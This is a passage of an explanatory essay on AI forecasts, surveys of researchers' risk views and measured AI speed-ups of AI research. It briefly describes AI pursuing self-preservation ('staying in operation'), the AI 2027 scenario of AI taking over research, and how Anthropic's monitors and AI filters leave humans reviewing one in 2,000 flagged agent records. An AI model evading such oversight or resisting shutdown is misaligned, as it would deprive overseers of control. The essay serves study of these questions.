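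The team also surveyed a fresh sample, of whom 289 answered the question about human-level AI. Their date was 2060, close to the 2058 given by the 2016 respondents, although the fresh sample had an easier target (at least 90% of economically relevant tasks instead of all of them) and might have been expected to give an earlier date. The answers depended far more on the phrasing of the question than on the year it was asked, so they do not reflect a firm view of the date. Researchers who had to name the year for a given probability gave timelines 57% shorter than those who had to give the probability for a given year. At that rate, a person who would answer 50 years to one question would answer about 21 to the other.

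Between 2016 and 2019, researchers moved their forecasts for nearer milestones much earlier but left their forecasts for human-level AI where they were. In 2016 they gave a 50% chance that AI would write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, and in 2019 they gave the same chance by 2034. AI Impacts found in later surveys that researchers had begun to move their forecasts for human-level AI earlier too.

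### Forecasts that came too late

In recent years, researchers have more often asked forecasters to predict test scores that will be known within a year or two. The Forecasting Research Institute does this in a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its *Wave 2* (2025) gathered answers from 277 experts and 58 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. A later wave included questions about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that scores released after the survey closed suggest the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

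Forecasts of AI progress are sometimes accurate and sometimes too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with the results. The forecasts were about right on RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, and on the mathematics test FrontierMath. They were fairly close on operating a computer and on fixing bugs in real software. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, they were 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI suspects that some forecasters judged by how hard the test looked instead of extending the existing trend.

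QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, rose from about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In between, Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43. The correction explains little of the rise: even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been unsolvable, excluding them would have raised the 5% score only to about 9%.

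In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming that it comes before 2100. AGI here means a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, a higher bar than human-level AI as defined earlier. The experts underestimated test scores, which is some reason to suspect that these dates are too late. But Mitchell's point about names applies, since a model that solves nearly every problem in a mathematics test may still be a poor lawyer or manager.

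### Laboratory leaders and AI 2027

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He did not say whose code he meant. He was probably too early even at Anthropic, where one would expect the share to be unusually high. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote over 80% of the code accepted into the company's software in May 2026, eight months after the six-month deadline. But the share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so a prediction of little change would have been much further off.

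Elon Musk promised in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million fully self-driving cars within a year, but it did not. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg wrote in 2008 that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. In late 2026 people still disagree over whether any model has. If none has, Legg's date was too early, but it may still prove closer than most of his colleagues' forecasts. It will be closer than the 2060 forecast from Zhang's sample if human-level AI arrives before about 2042.

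The most detailed recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people by the end of 2027. In early 2026, the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It estimated that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the other predictions were on track. At that pace, a year of the scenario would take about eighteen months. The group was grading its own work, but the slower pace counts against its forecast. It had presented the scenario as one plausible course of events.

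### When the wording prevents a score

Some forecasts cannot be scored even after the deadline. In *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, the forecasting site Metaculus asked users to predict the highest Tier 4 score before September 2026, then annulled that part of the question. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster checks their own predictions for the year. They predicted that AI would solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and several systems got perfect scores. They also predicted that AI would write a publishable mathematics paper from scratch. AI agents had proved or refuted more than a dozen open conjectures, but several people doubted that the agents could explain the results well enough for a paper, and the forecaster called the outcome ambiguous.

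*Introducing LEAP* described the experts as giving slow AI progress by 2030 a 28% chance, but the question had asked them what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each of three scenarios (slow, moderate or rapid progress) as the best match for reality. A critic called this a major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's report, because someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and someone who is 99% sure of it both answer 30%. Nobody can calculate from these predicted vote shares how likely the panel thought slow progress was.

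### The record side by side

| Who | When | Forecast | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Computer is chess champion within 10 years | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 | Too soon |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines can do any human work within 20 years | Not by 1980 | Too soon |
| Good | 1962 | Machine able to set off an explosion in science by 1978 | Not by 1978 | Too soon |
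| Minsky | 1967 | AI "substantially solved" within a generation | Not by the 1990s | Too soon |
| Legg | 2008 | AI passes human level in the mid-2020s | Disputed in 2026 | Unsettled |
| Musk | 2019 | Over a million self-driving Teslas within a year | Not by 2020 | Too soon |
| Forecasters assessed by Epoch AI | For 2025 | Scores on RE-Bench and FrontierMath | About as forecast | None |
| The same forecasters | For 2025 | Score on Cybench | 20 points higher | Too late |
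| Amodei | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within 3 to 6 months | Over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 | Probably too soon |
| AI Futures Project | April 2025 | Pace of progress during 2025 | About 65% of that pace | Too soon |
| LEAP experts | For 2026 | 14% on hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems | Progress faster than forecast, according to the Forecasting Research Institute | Too late |

More forecasts in the table were too early than too late, but this doesn't show which error is more common, because people remember and quote spectacular failures. The forecasts don't share a single constant bias. The founders expected machines that could do everything too soon, while recent panels have been about right or too late on particular tests. Amodei and the AI Futures Project, who expected faster progress than most, were too early even when forecasting a year or less ahead. Adding a decade to every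 forecast because Simon's failed would have improved Musk's but made the LEAP experts' coding forecast worse.

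## Whether researchers who expect human-level AI soon worry less about it

Several surveys have asked researchers both when they expect human-level AI and how dangerous they think it will be. Their answers can show whether those who expect it soon worry less than their colleagues, as the critics claim, but not whether they worry too little.

In the 1972 survey, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked British and American computer scientists when they expected intelligent machines and how great they thought the risk was that these machines would eventually take over human affairs. According to Müller and Bostrom (2016) in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, about half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. Michie's account is too short to show which group expected the machines sooner.

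### Two AGI conferences

In March 2009, Ben Goertzel and two co-authors surveyed 21 participants at the AGI-09 conference. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that 17 of them were doing AI research and six were doctoral students. The answers were not anonymous, and nobody knows the response rate. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median participant saw an even chance that by 2040 a machine would pass the Turing test by passing as a person in conversation.

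These timelines were unusually short. At a 2006 meeting of mostly academic AI researchers at Dartmouth College, 41% of those polled said machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said machines would never do so.

Goertzel and colleagues asked each participant how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first AI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the United States military or a company seeking profit. Four of the 21 participants, nearly a fifth, put it above 60% in all three cases, so some people who worked on AGI and expected it within decades still worried about it. But only four participants gave the same estimate for all three builders. Most thought the danger depended on who built the machine, and several were more afraid of what people would do with it than of the machine itself. A high estimate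 may therefore reflect distrust of the army rather than a belief that alignment is hard.

The published charts list the participants in the same order, so a reader can match each person's predicted dates with that person's fears. With 21 people, though, only a strong link would be statistically significant by the usual standard. The correlation would have to be above about 0.43 or below about −0.43, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no link.

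Goertzel and the writer James Barrat ran a simpler survey after the AGI-11 conference in 2011. They emailed participants two questions, and 60 of the more than 200 people who had registered answered. *AGI-11 survey* (Mills 2018) reports that nearly half of the respondents expected AGI before 2030. About 85% answered "true" to the statement that AGI "(however I define it) will be a net positive event for humankind".

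The respondents expected AGI soon and overwhelmingly welcomed it, but their answers don't show whether they were as overconfident about safety as critics claim, because the only choices were "true" and "false". Someone who saw a 60% chance of a wonderful future and a 40% chance of extinction might have chosen "true", and so might someone who saw no danger at all. Many respondents complained in the comments about the lack of options.

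The totals also don't show whether the pessimists had short timelines. Suppose that exactly half of the 60 expected AGI before 2030 and that nine answered "false". Pessimists could then make up 30% of the people with short timelines, if all nine were in that half, or none of them, if all nine were in the other half. The results that Mills gives fit both possibilities.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

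The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They then told respondents to assume such a machine would exist at some point, and to assign probabilities adding up to 100% to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

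This is a better test than AGI-11, because respondents could express both hope and fear. Telling them to assume the machine exists also matters, because otherwise someone who doubted it would ever arrive would give a low risk, however dangerous they thought it would be.

| Group | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance | Extremely good | Good | Neutral | Bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
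| AGI conferences, Oxford | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

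The people at the AGI conferences expected human-level AI ten years earlier than the most-cited authors did, and thought existential catastrophe three times as likely. They also expected the fastest progress afterwards. Their median probability that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of reaching human level was 90%, compared with 50% among the most-cited authors. This group was the most alarmed of the four, though it should have been the least alarmed if short timelines made people complacent.

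The AGI group also gave "extremely good" a higher probability than the most-cited authors did. It gave the two extremes a combined probability of 52%, compared with 28% from the most-cited authors, so it expected AI to matter more, for better or worse.

Responses from the theory conference make it doubtful that earlier predicted dates explain the greater fear. Many participants were sceptical of claims that AI would be easy, and their median date was only two years earlier than that of the most-cited authors. Yet they put the chance of catastrophe at 18%, more than twice as high. Müller and Bostrom describe this as a difference between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, although they also say that the vast majority of the AGI participants did technical work. Both of the more alarmed groups had also attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom helped organize, one of which was about the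 impacts and risks of AGI. People who travel to such events were probably already interested in the risks.

The outcome figures are means, which a few very high answers can pull up. If two people in ten put the chance of catastrophe at 90% and the other eight put it at 5%, the mean is 22%. The AGI group's 24% could therefore come from a very worried minority, even if most of the group was much less worried. The overall figure of 18% also depends on who answered, because AGI participants gave 42% of the responses. If each group had equal weight, it would be 14%.

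Some people refused on principle, including Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had spoken at the theory conference. He called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who had not replied and pressed them by email, and three then answered. Their answers gave no sign that non-respondents expected AI later than respondents did. But three answers are very few, and the comparison did not cover how worried people were about AI.

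### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts ran the largest surveys, questioning authors from leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which offered $50 for taking part and received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15%. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, a rate of 17%. AI Impacts asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a much higher bar than Müller and Bostrom's.

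| Survey | Year with a 50% chance of such machines | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Share who wanted more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 5% | 49% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 5% | 68% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% | 70% |

Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers expected human-level AI moved 13 years earlier. The median chance they gave to an outcome such as human extinction did not change, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. On their own, these figures seem to support the critics, since researchers came to expect AI sooner and worried less about it.

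Other answers from the same surveys don't suggest that researchers became less worried between 2022 and 2023. When AI Impacts asked about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, the mean probability was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023. In the outcome question, the mean chances of extremely good and extremely bad results both fell, so respondents moved towards the middle. The two groups of respondents also differed. In 2022, 73% of those who started the survey finished it, compared with 95% in 2023, and people who finish a long questionnaire about the future of AI may be more worried than those who give up.

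The unchanged median can also count against the researchers. If developers need time to make AI safe, losing 13 years of preparation should make a catastrophe more likely, but respondents as a group did not raise their estimates. They may have thought that safety research was also speeding up, or that time makes little difference, or they may never have connected the two questions. Failing to connect them would be a mild form of the complacency that critics describe, but it would apply to the whole field and not especially to people with short timelines.

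The risk estimates are too rough to support fine comparisons. Some respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment by any route, and their median was 5%. Others estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second event is only one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. If a change of wording can double the median when it should not raise it at all, a difference of a few points between respondents who expect human-level AI soon and those who expect it later means little.

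Researchers' views on how hard it is to make AI safe are better evidence of whether they underestimate that difficulty than the probabilities they give for doom. AI Impacts summarized for survey respondents an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 57% of respondents called this problem harder or much harder than other problems in AI, and 54% called it very important or among the most important in the field. But they generally did not think it more valuable to work on *today* than other problems.

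Grace and colleagues also found that respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years sooner than other respondents. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 10%, compared with 5% for people educated in Europe or North America. On the broader question about outcomes, the Asian group's median for "extremely bad" was 5%, the same as elsewhere. Neither result fits the idea that researchers who expect human-level AI sooner worry less about it.

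People who had thought a lot about the question gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little. A more dramatic comparison from the same study should be treated with caution because two of the tables appear to conflict. In one, 71% of those who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. In the other, people who had "thought more" gave that outcome a median chance of 5%, so the two figures can't both describe the same people.

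Testing the critics' claim requires sorting respondents by the date they gave, and none of these comparisons does that. AI Impacts has published its anonymized data, as Müller and Bostrom did with theirs, so anyone can check whether respondents who gave earlier dates worried less. The wording of the date question again made a large difference (an even chance within 17 years on one form and within 34 on the other), so an analyst would have to compare people who answered the same form.

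The 2023 survey also asked for a safety forecast: how likely it was that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for a typical leading system's choices. Of those asked, 61% put the chance below 40%. In 2028 it may be possible to check whether the respondents with short timelines were too hopeful.

### What Field measured

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. He asked when people thought we *should* build it: never; eventually, but not soon; soon, but not as fast as possible; or as fast as possible. Field uses "timelines" to mean these preferences, not forecasts, so the results don't prove that people who expect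 AGI soon ignore the danger.

Respondents' wishes about timing were correlated with their beliefs about danger. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), people who wanted AGI soon gave an average of 3.4 to the statement that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, while those who never wanted it gave 1.8. The word "always" makes the statement a strong claim, because an off switch helps only if somebody notices the bad behaviour in time and can still use it. But 3.4 is only a little above neutral. The belief may also lead to the wish, since a person who thinks AI will be easy to stop has less reason to delay it.

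Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the fewest ideas from safety research. One is "instrumental convergence", the tendency of capable systems to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying in operation, whatever their final goal. Only 21% said they knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Another is "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems that become more capable than people. Among respondents familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

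Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That is plausible, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The link between familiarity and scepticism was also weak in places. For example, familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it could account for only about 5% of the variation in that view.

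He also ran a small experiment in which he randomly assigned respondents one of four short readings, including a warning about AI by Russell and a news article that did not mention AGI or extinction. People's views shifted slightly towards concern, but the changes were too small to rule out chance. A reading of under five minutes is a weak test of whether knowledge changes people's views, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

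The contrast between safety researchers and everyone else was sharper. Safety researchers gave the off-switch statement an average of 1.29, compared with 2.93 among academics. But probably only seven safety researchers answered, since they made up 9% of the sample and all nine averages printed for them match whole numbers divided by seven. Most had come through the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also paid for the study, so their agreement may reflect what the fellowship teaches or whom it admits.

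The item in Field's survey closest to a question about timing was the statement that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". About 42% of respondents agreed. Academics averaged 3.18 and safety researchers 1.86. Contrary to the critics' account, people dismissed the danger because they thought AGI was distant, and safety researchers, who took the danger most seriously, were also the most inclined to think that existing machine learning methods could produce AGI. However, the statement combines an opinion about timing with one about whether to worry. Someone who expects AGI next year would reject it just as firmly whether they were terrified or not worried at all.

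### Why group averages cannot settle the question

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the most worried group also expected human-level AI soonest, but the critics could still be right that individual researchers who expect it sooner worry less. Suppose four people at an AGI conference expect it in 2025, 2035, 2045 and 2055, and put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% respectively. Four highly cited authors expect it in 2035, 2045, 2055 and 2065, and put the risk at 2%, 6%, 10% and 14%. The conference group has the earlier average date (2040 against 2050) and the higher average risk (25% against 8%), much as in the real survey. Yet within each group, the sooner people expect human-level AI, the less they worry. Statisticians call it the ecological fallacy to infer a pattern among individuals from group averages like these.

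Pairing each person's forecast with that person's level of worry would avoid this mistake, but the result would still depend on who is in the sample. Suppose a sample has 40 researchers, ten for each combination of expecting human-level AI soon or late and being worried or calm. Forecast and worry are unrelated, since half of each forecast group is worried. If the sample also included ten safety researchers who chose their work because they expect AI soon and fear it, 20 of the 30 people who expect AI soon would be worried (67%), compared with 10 of the 20 who expect it late (50%). If the ten additions were instead engineers who joined a laboratory because they expect AI soon and look forward to it, only 10 of the 30 would be worried (33%). Those who expect AI soon would therefore be more worried than the others in the first sample and less worried in the second, even though the original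 40 researchers hold the same views in both.

Something like the first case probably explains the views of the forecasters in Epoch AI's comparison of predictions for 2025 with the results. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. They had much shorter timelines and were much more worried than the AI Impacts respondents. Epoch AI describes this combination as fairly common within the AI safety community. People who hold both views have a strong reason to work on safety and spend time forecasting AI, so their answers are a poor guide to how short timelines affect other researchers' level of worry.

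AI Impacts tried to keep this kind of selection small. Its invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and just 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compared samples of respondents and non-respondents, and found that people working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents. The survey therefore under-represents companies, which build most of the frontier models. Industry and academic respondents gave the same median chance of an extremely bad outcome, 5%. However, "industry" covers far more than the frontier laboratories, and the people who build the most capable models could hold different views from other industry researchers.

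### Expecting AI soon, wanting it soon and discounting the danger

In 1999 Yudkowsky wanted the singularity as soon as possible, expected it soon and gave little thought to how it could go wrong. Many survey respondents held one of these attitudes without the others, though cases like his make the three look like a single attitude. Epoch AI's forecasters expected AI soon and feared it. Field did not ask his respondents when they expected AGI, so those who wanted it soon may not have expected it soon. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents as a group expected human-level machines much sooner than respondents had a year before, but they were divided over the pace they preferred. 38% said that faster AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% said that slower progress would.

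Researchers can be optimistic about AI overall and still take the danger seriously. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome such as human extinction. A person can support building AI despite that risk if they think the benefits are large enough or that somebody else will build it anyway.

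The surveys give little support to the claim that researchers who expect human-level AI soon worry less about it. The groups with the earliest dates were usually at least as worried as the rest. There is better support for the narrower claim that people who *want* AI soon tend to think it will be easier to control. That evidence comes mainly from one small survey and does not show whether the desire causes the belief or the reverse. The link could still matter a great deal at the frontier laboratories if they attract people who want AI soon, but these surveys reached too few of their staff to tell.

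Field's results suggest that persuading researchers that AI is further away could make them less careful, since so many of his respondents accepted distance as a reason not to worry. It would make them more careful if short timelines caused complacency. Critics can instead challenge the doubtful belief that an off switch would work, which doesn't require agreeing on a date first.

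## How much AI speeds up AI research: belief and measurement

One might expect researchers to know how much AI speeds up AI research today, because they use the tools every day, whereas surveys about human-level AI ask people to judge a machine that nobody has built. The size of the speed-up matters a great deal for rapid unplanned development, because it drives the feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI. A laboratory that underestimates the speed-up may not have its safeguards ready when progress accelerates. Overestimating it may lead a laboratory to leave safety work to AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) that can't finish it in time.

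### A trial with a stopwatch

In the first half of 2025, METR, a research organization that assesses risks from frontier AI, compared software developers' beliefs about how AI affected their speed with how long their work took (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 developers of large open-source programs and paid them $150 an hour. On average, they had worked on their program for five years and made 1,500 changes to it.

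Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use generative AI. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool, and most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took. Together, the developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

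Some earlier experiments had counted lines of code or code changes, which can rise without any gain in productivity if AI writes longer code or developers split their work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this problem by having developers define each task before the coin flip and then measuring the time it took.

METR reports the percentage change in the time work takes when developers are allowed to use AI. A minus sign means less time, and a plus sign means more. These percentages measure time, not speed. Work that takes 20% less time goes 1.25 times as fast (1 divided by 0.8), and work that takes 19% more time goes 0.84 times as fast.

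Before they started, the developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%. Afterward, they believed the reduction had been 20%. Their measured time increased by 19% with AI. METR had also asked outside experts to predict the result. Economists predicted a 39% reduction, and machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at frontier laboratories, predicted a 38% reduction.

The trial had only 16 developers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, and METR's range runs from 2% to 39%. But even a 2% slowdown is 22 percentage points away from what the developers believed. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that they misjudged AI's effect than that AI slowed them down a lot.

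The misjudgement is surprising because the developers got quick feedback, which forecasters of human-level AI lack. They finished a task every few hours and still ended with almost the same belief they started with. One likely reason is that nobody does the same task twice, so a developer who finishes in two hours with AI never finds out that the task would have taken an hour and forty minutes without it.

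Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence that five contributed, evidence against six, and no clear answer for the other nine. Several of the five are specific to this kind of work. The programs averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict quality standards, and the developers already knew them well. Becker's team warned against concluding that AI is useless elsewhere or that later models would not help. AI researchers, who often write short programs to try out an idea, might gain more.

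### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported an estimated change of −18% for the returning developers (range −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new recruits (range −15% to +9%). Both ranges include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

METR nevertheless thinks the true saving is probably larger, because many of the people and tasks that AI helps most were missing from the data. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours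 but that would otherwise take 20.

Suppose a developer has two tasks that would each take 20 hours by hand, and AI cuts the first to 2 hours but has no effect on the second. With AI, the total falls from 40 hours to 22, a 45% reduction. If the developer leaves the first task out of the experiment, METR measures no change. Some participants also ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could not say how long a task had taken.

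This explanation relies partly on the developers' own judgement. When developers hold back a task, the study misses a time saving only if AI would have helped with that task, and the earlier trial showed that developers can be badly wrong about how much AI helps. METR calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the improvement since early 2025. Still, the estimate for the ten returning developers is 37 points more favourable to AI than the estimate for all 16 in the first trial, although the two ranges overlap slightly.

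| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Equivalent speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast, early 2025 | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61 |
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.64 |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84 |
| Measured from August 2025, returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22 |
| Measured from August 2025, new recruits | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04 |

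### Faster work and more valuable work

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. It asked how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more useful their work had become (value). The median respondent reported a threefold speed-up. The median reported gain in value was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

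AI can increase a researcher's speed much more than the value of her work, because people change what they do when a task takes less time. Suppose a researcher spends 38 hours of a 40-hour week on her usual work, without AI, and the other two using AI to build an interactive chart that would have taken her 40 hours by hand. The week's output would have taken 78 hours without AI, so she has nearly doubled her speed. But the chart isn't worth a week of work to her, so she would never have made it by hand. The value of her week's work has changed only by the value of the chart minus the value of two hours of her usual work.

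METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more realistic, or they may have put too much weight on it. Their work may also suit AI less well, or they may be less free to switch to tasks that suit it better. METR weakly favors the first explanation. If that is right, one well-publicized measurement can correct some of the error.

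METR also looked at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could examine the published work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. The sample is another reason for caution, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. Those who use AI most reported the largest gains, and they may also be the most likely to answer a survey about AI.

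### When only part of the work gets faster

Even someone who knows exactly how much AI speeds up a task can overestimate how much it speeds up a whole project. If a project takes 100 days and AI makes 80 days of that work ten times faster, that part takes 8 days. The other 20 days don't change, so the project takes 28 days, a speedup of about 3.6 times.

If AI instantly did 80 days' work of a 100-day project, the project would still take 20 days, so speeding up that work alone could never make the project go more than five times as fast. This limit is called Amdahl's law, after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl. The law also implies that the last parts to be automated speed up a project the most. If AI made 90 of the 100 days' work ten times faster, the project would go 5.3 times as fast. If it did the same for all 100, the project would go ten times as fast.

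The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code is now the bottleneck at Anthropic, and that the company calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, cite an Anthropic estimate that Claude spends about 80% of the time in its working sessions waiting for a human.

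A company that wants to go faster will therefore try to spend less time on human review, which is also one of its safeguards. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week as possibly harmful. After other AI systems filter and summarize them, people read about 50, or one in 2,000. If the filters work well, those may be the 50 that most need human review, but the company's safety then depends on AI systems judging other AI systems. The pressure to cut human review would exist even if everyone at the company judged the risks correctly.

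### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates the company's research and engineering work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The share of work that AI "leads", with people supervising only at a high level, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. By August, AI was doing a large part or all of the work in more than 90% of cases, often under close human direction.

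Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and they may overstate AI's role. If they overstated it equally throughout, the rise would still be real. A more serious limitation is that the index measures how much of the work AI leads, not how much faster the research goes. If 26% of working time fell to zero and the rest stayed the same, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

Pistillo and colleagues argue that the rise also means Anthropic is increasingly handing over important decisions, such as safety assessments, to AI. Their evidence does not fully support this claim. They acknowledge that people at the frontier laboratories still set the general direction of research and make the major decisions about whether to go ahead.

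OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the priorities. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

According to Willison's (2026) description of a chart in OpenAI's report, the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 by late August. Pistillo and colleagues report that by November, OpenAI's research organization was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. These figures show how much agent work OpenAI pays for but not how much of it is useful, although the company would hardly pay so much if none of it were. Anthropic's report that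 its engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 has a similar weakness, because it measures the amount of code, the kind of count that METR designed its trial to avoid.

A more informative measure is whether a company's models are improving faster than before. Anthropic had earlier looked for a sustained twofold acceleration in its own progress and reported that it had not found one. But in an assessment that Pistillo and colleagues cite, METR judged in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought that AI used inside the company was probably contributing. That month, Anthropic said in a filing with the US securities regulator that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

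Frontier laboratories have also been hiring quickly and buying more computing power, so the doubled rate does not mean that AI has doubled research productivity. The rate also applies only to well-specified tasks, where it is easy to tell whether a model has succeeded.

### A small error near the threshold

A modest speed-up can have a large effect if each improvement leads to another. Suppose a first improvement in AI is worth 1 unit and helps researchers make a second worth *f* units, where *f* is between 0 and 1. The second leads to a third worth *f* × *f*, and so on. The improvements after the first add up to *f* times the total, *G*, so *G* = 1 + *fG*, which gives *G* = 1/(1 − *f*).

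If *f* is 0.5, the total is 2 units, and if it is 0.9, the total is 10. At 1, every improvement leads to another just as large, and the total grows without limit. A researcher who thinks *f* is 0.5 when it is 0.6 expects a total of 2 instead of 2.5, which hardly matters. One who thinks it is 0.9 when it is 0.99 expects 10 instead of 100, and one who thinks it is 0.95 when it is 1 expects growth to fade when it will not. When *f* is near 1, a researcher needs to know it to within a few hundredths to make a useful forecast. METR's trials measured something much simpler, the time it takes to finish a programming task, and still left ranges of 37 and 47 percentage points.

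The fraction *f* differs from Chan and colleagues' *r*, the returns to research effort, although both have a threshold at 1. Their *r* describes what would happen after AI had taken over all AI research, while *f* can describe a laboratory where people still do much of the work.

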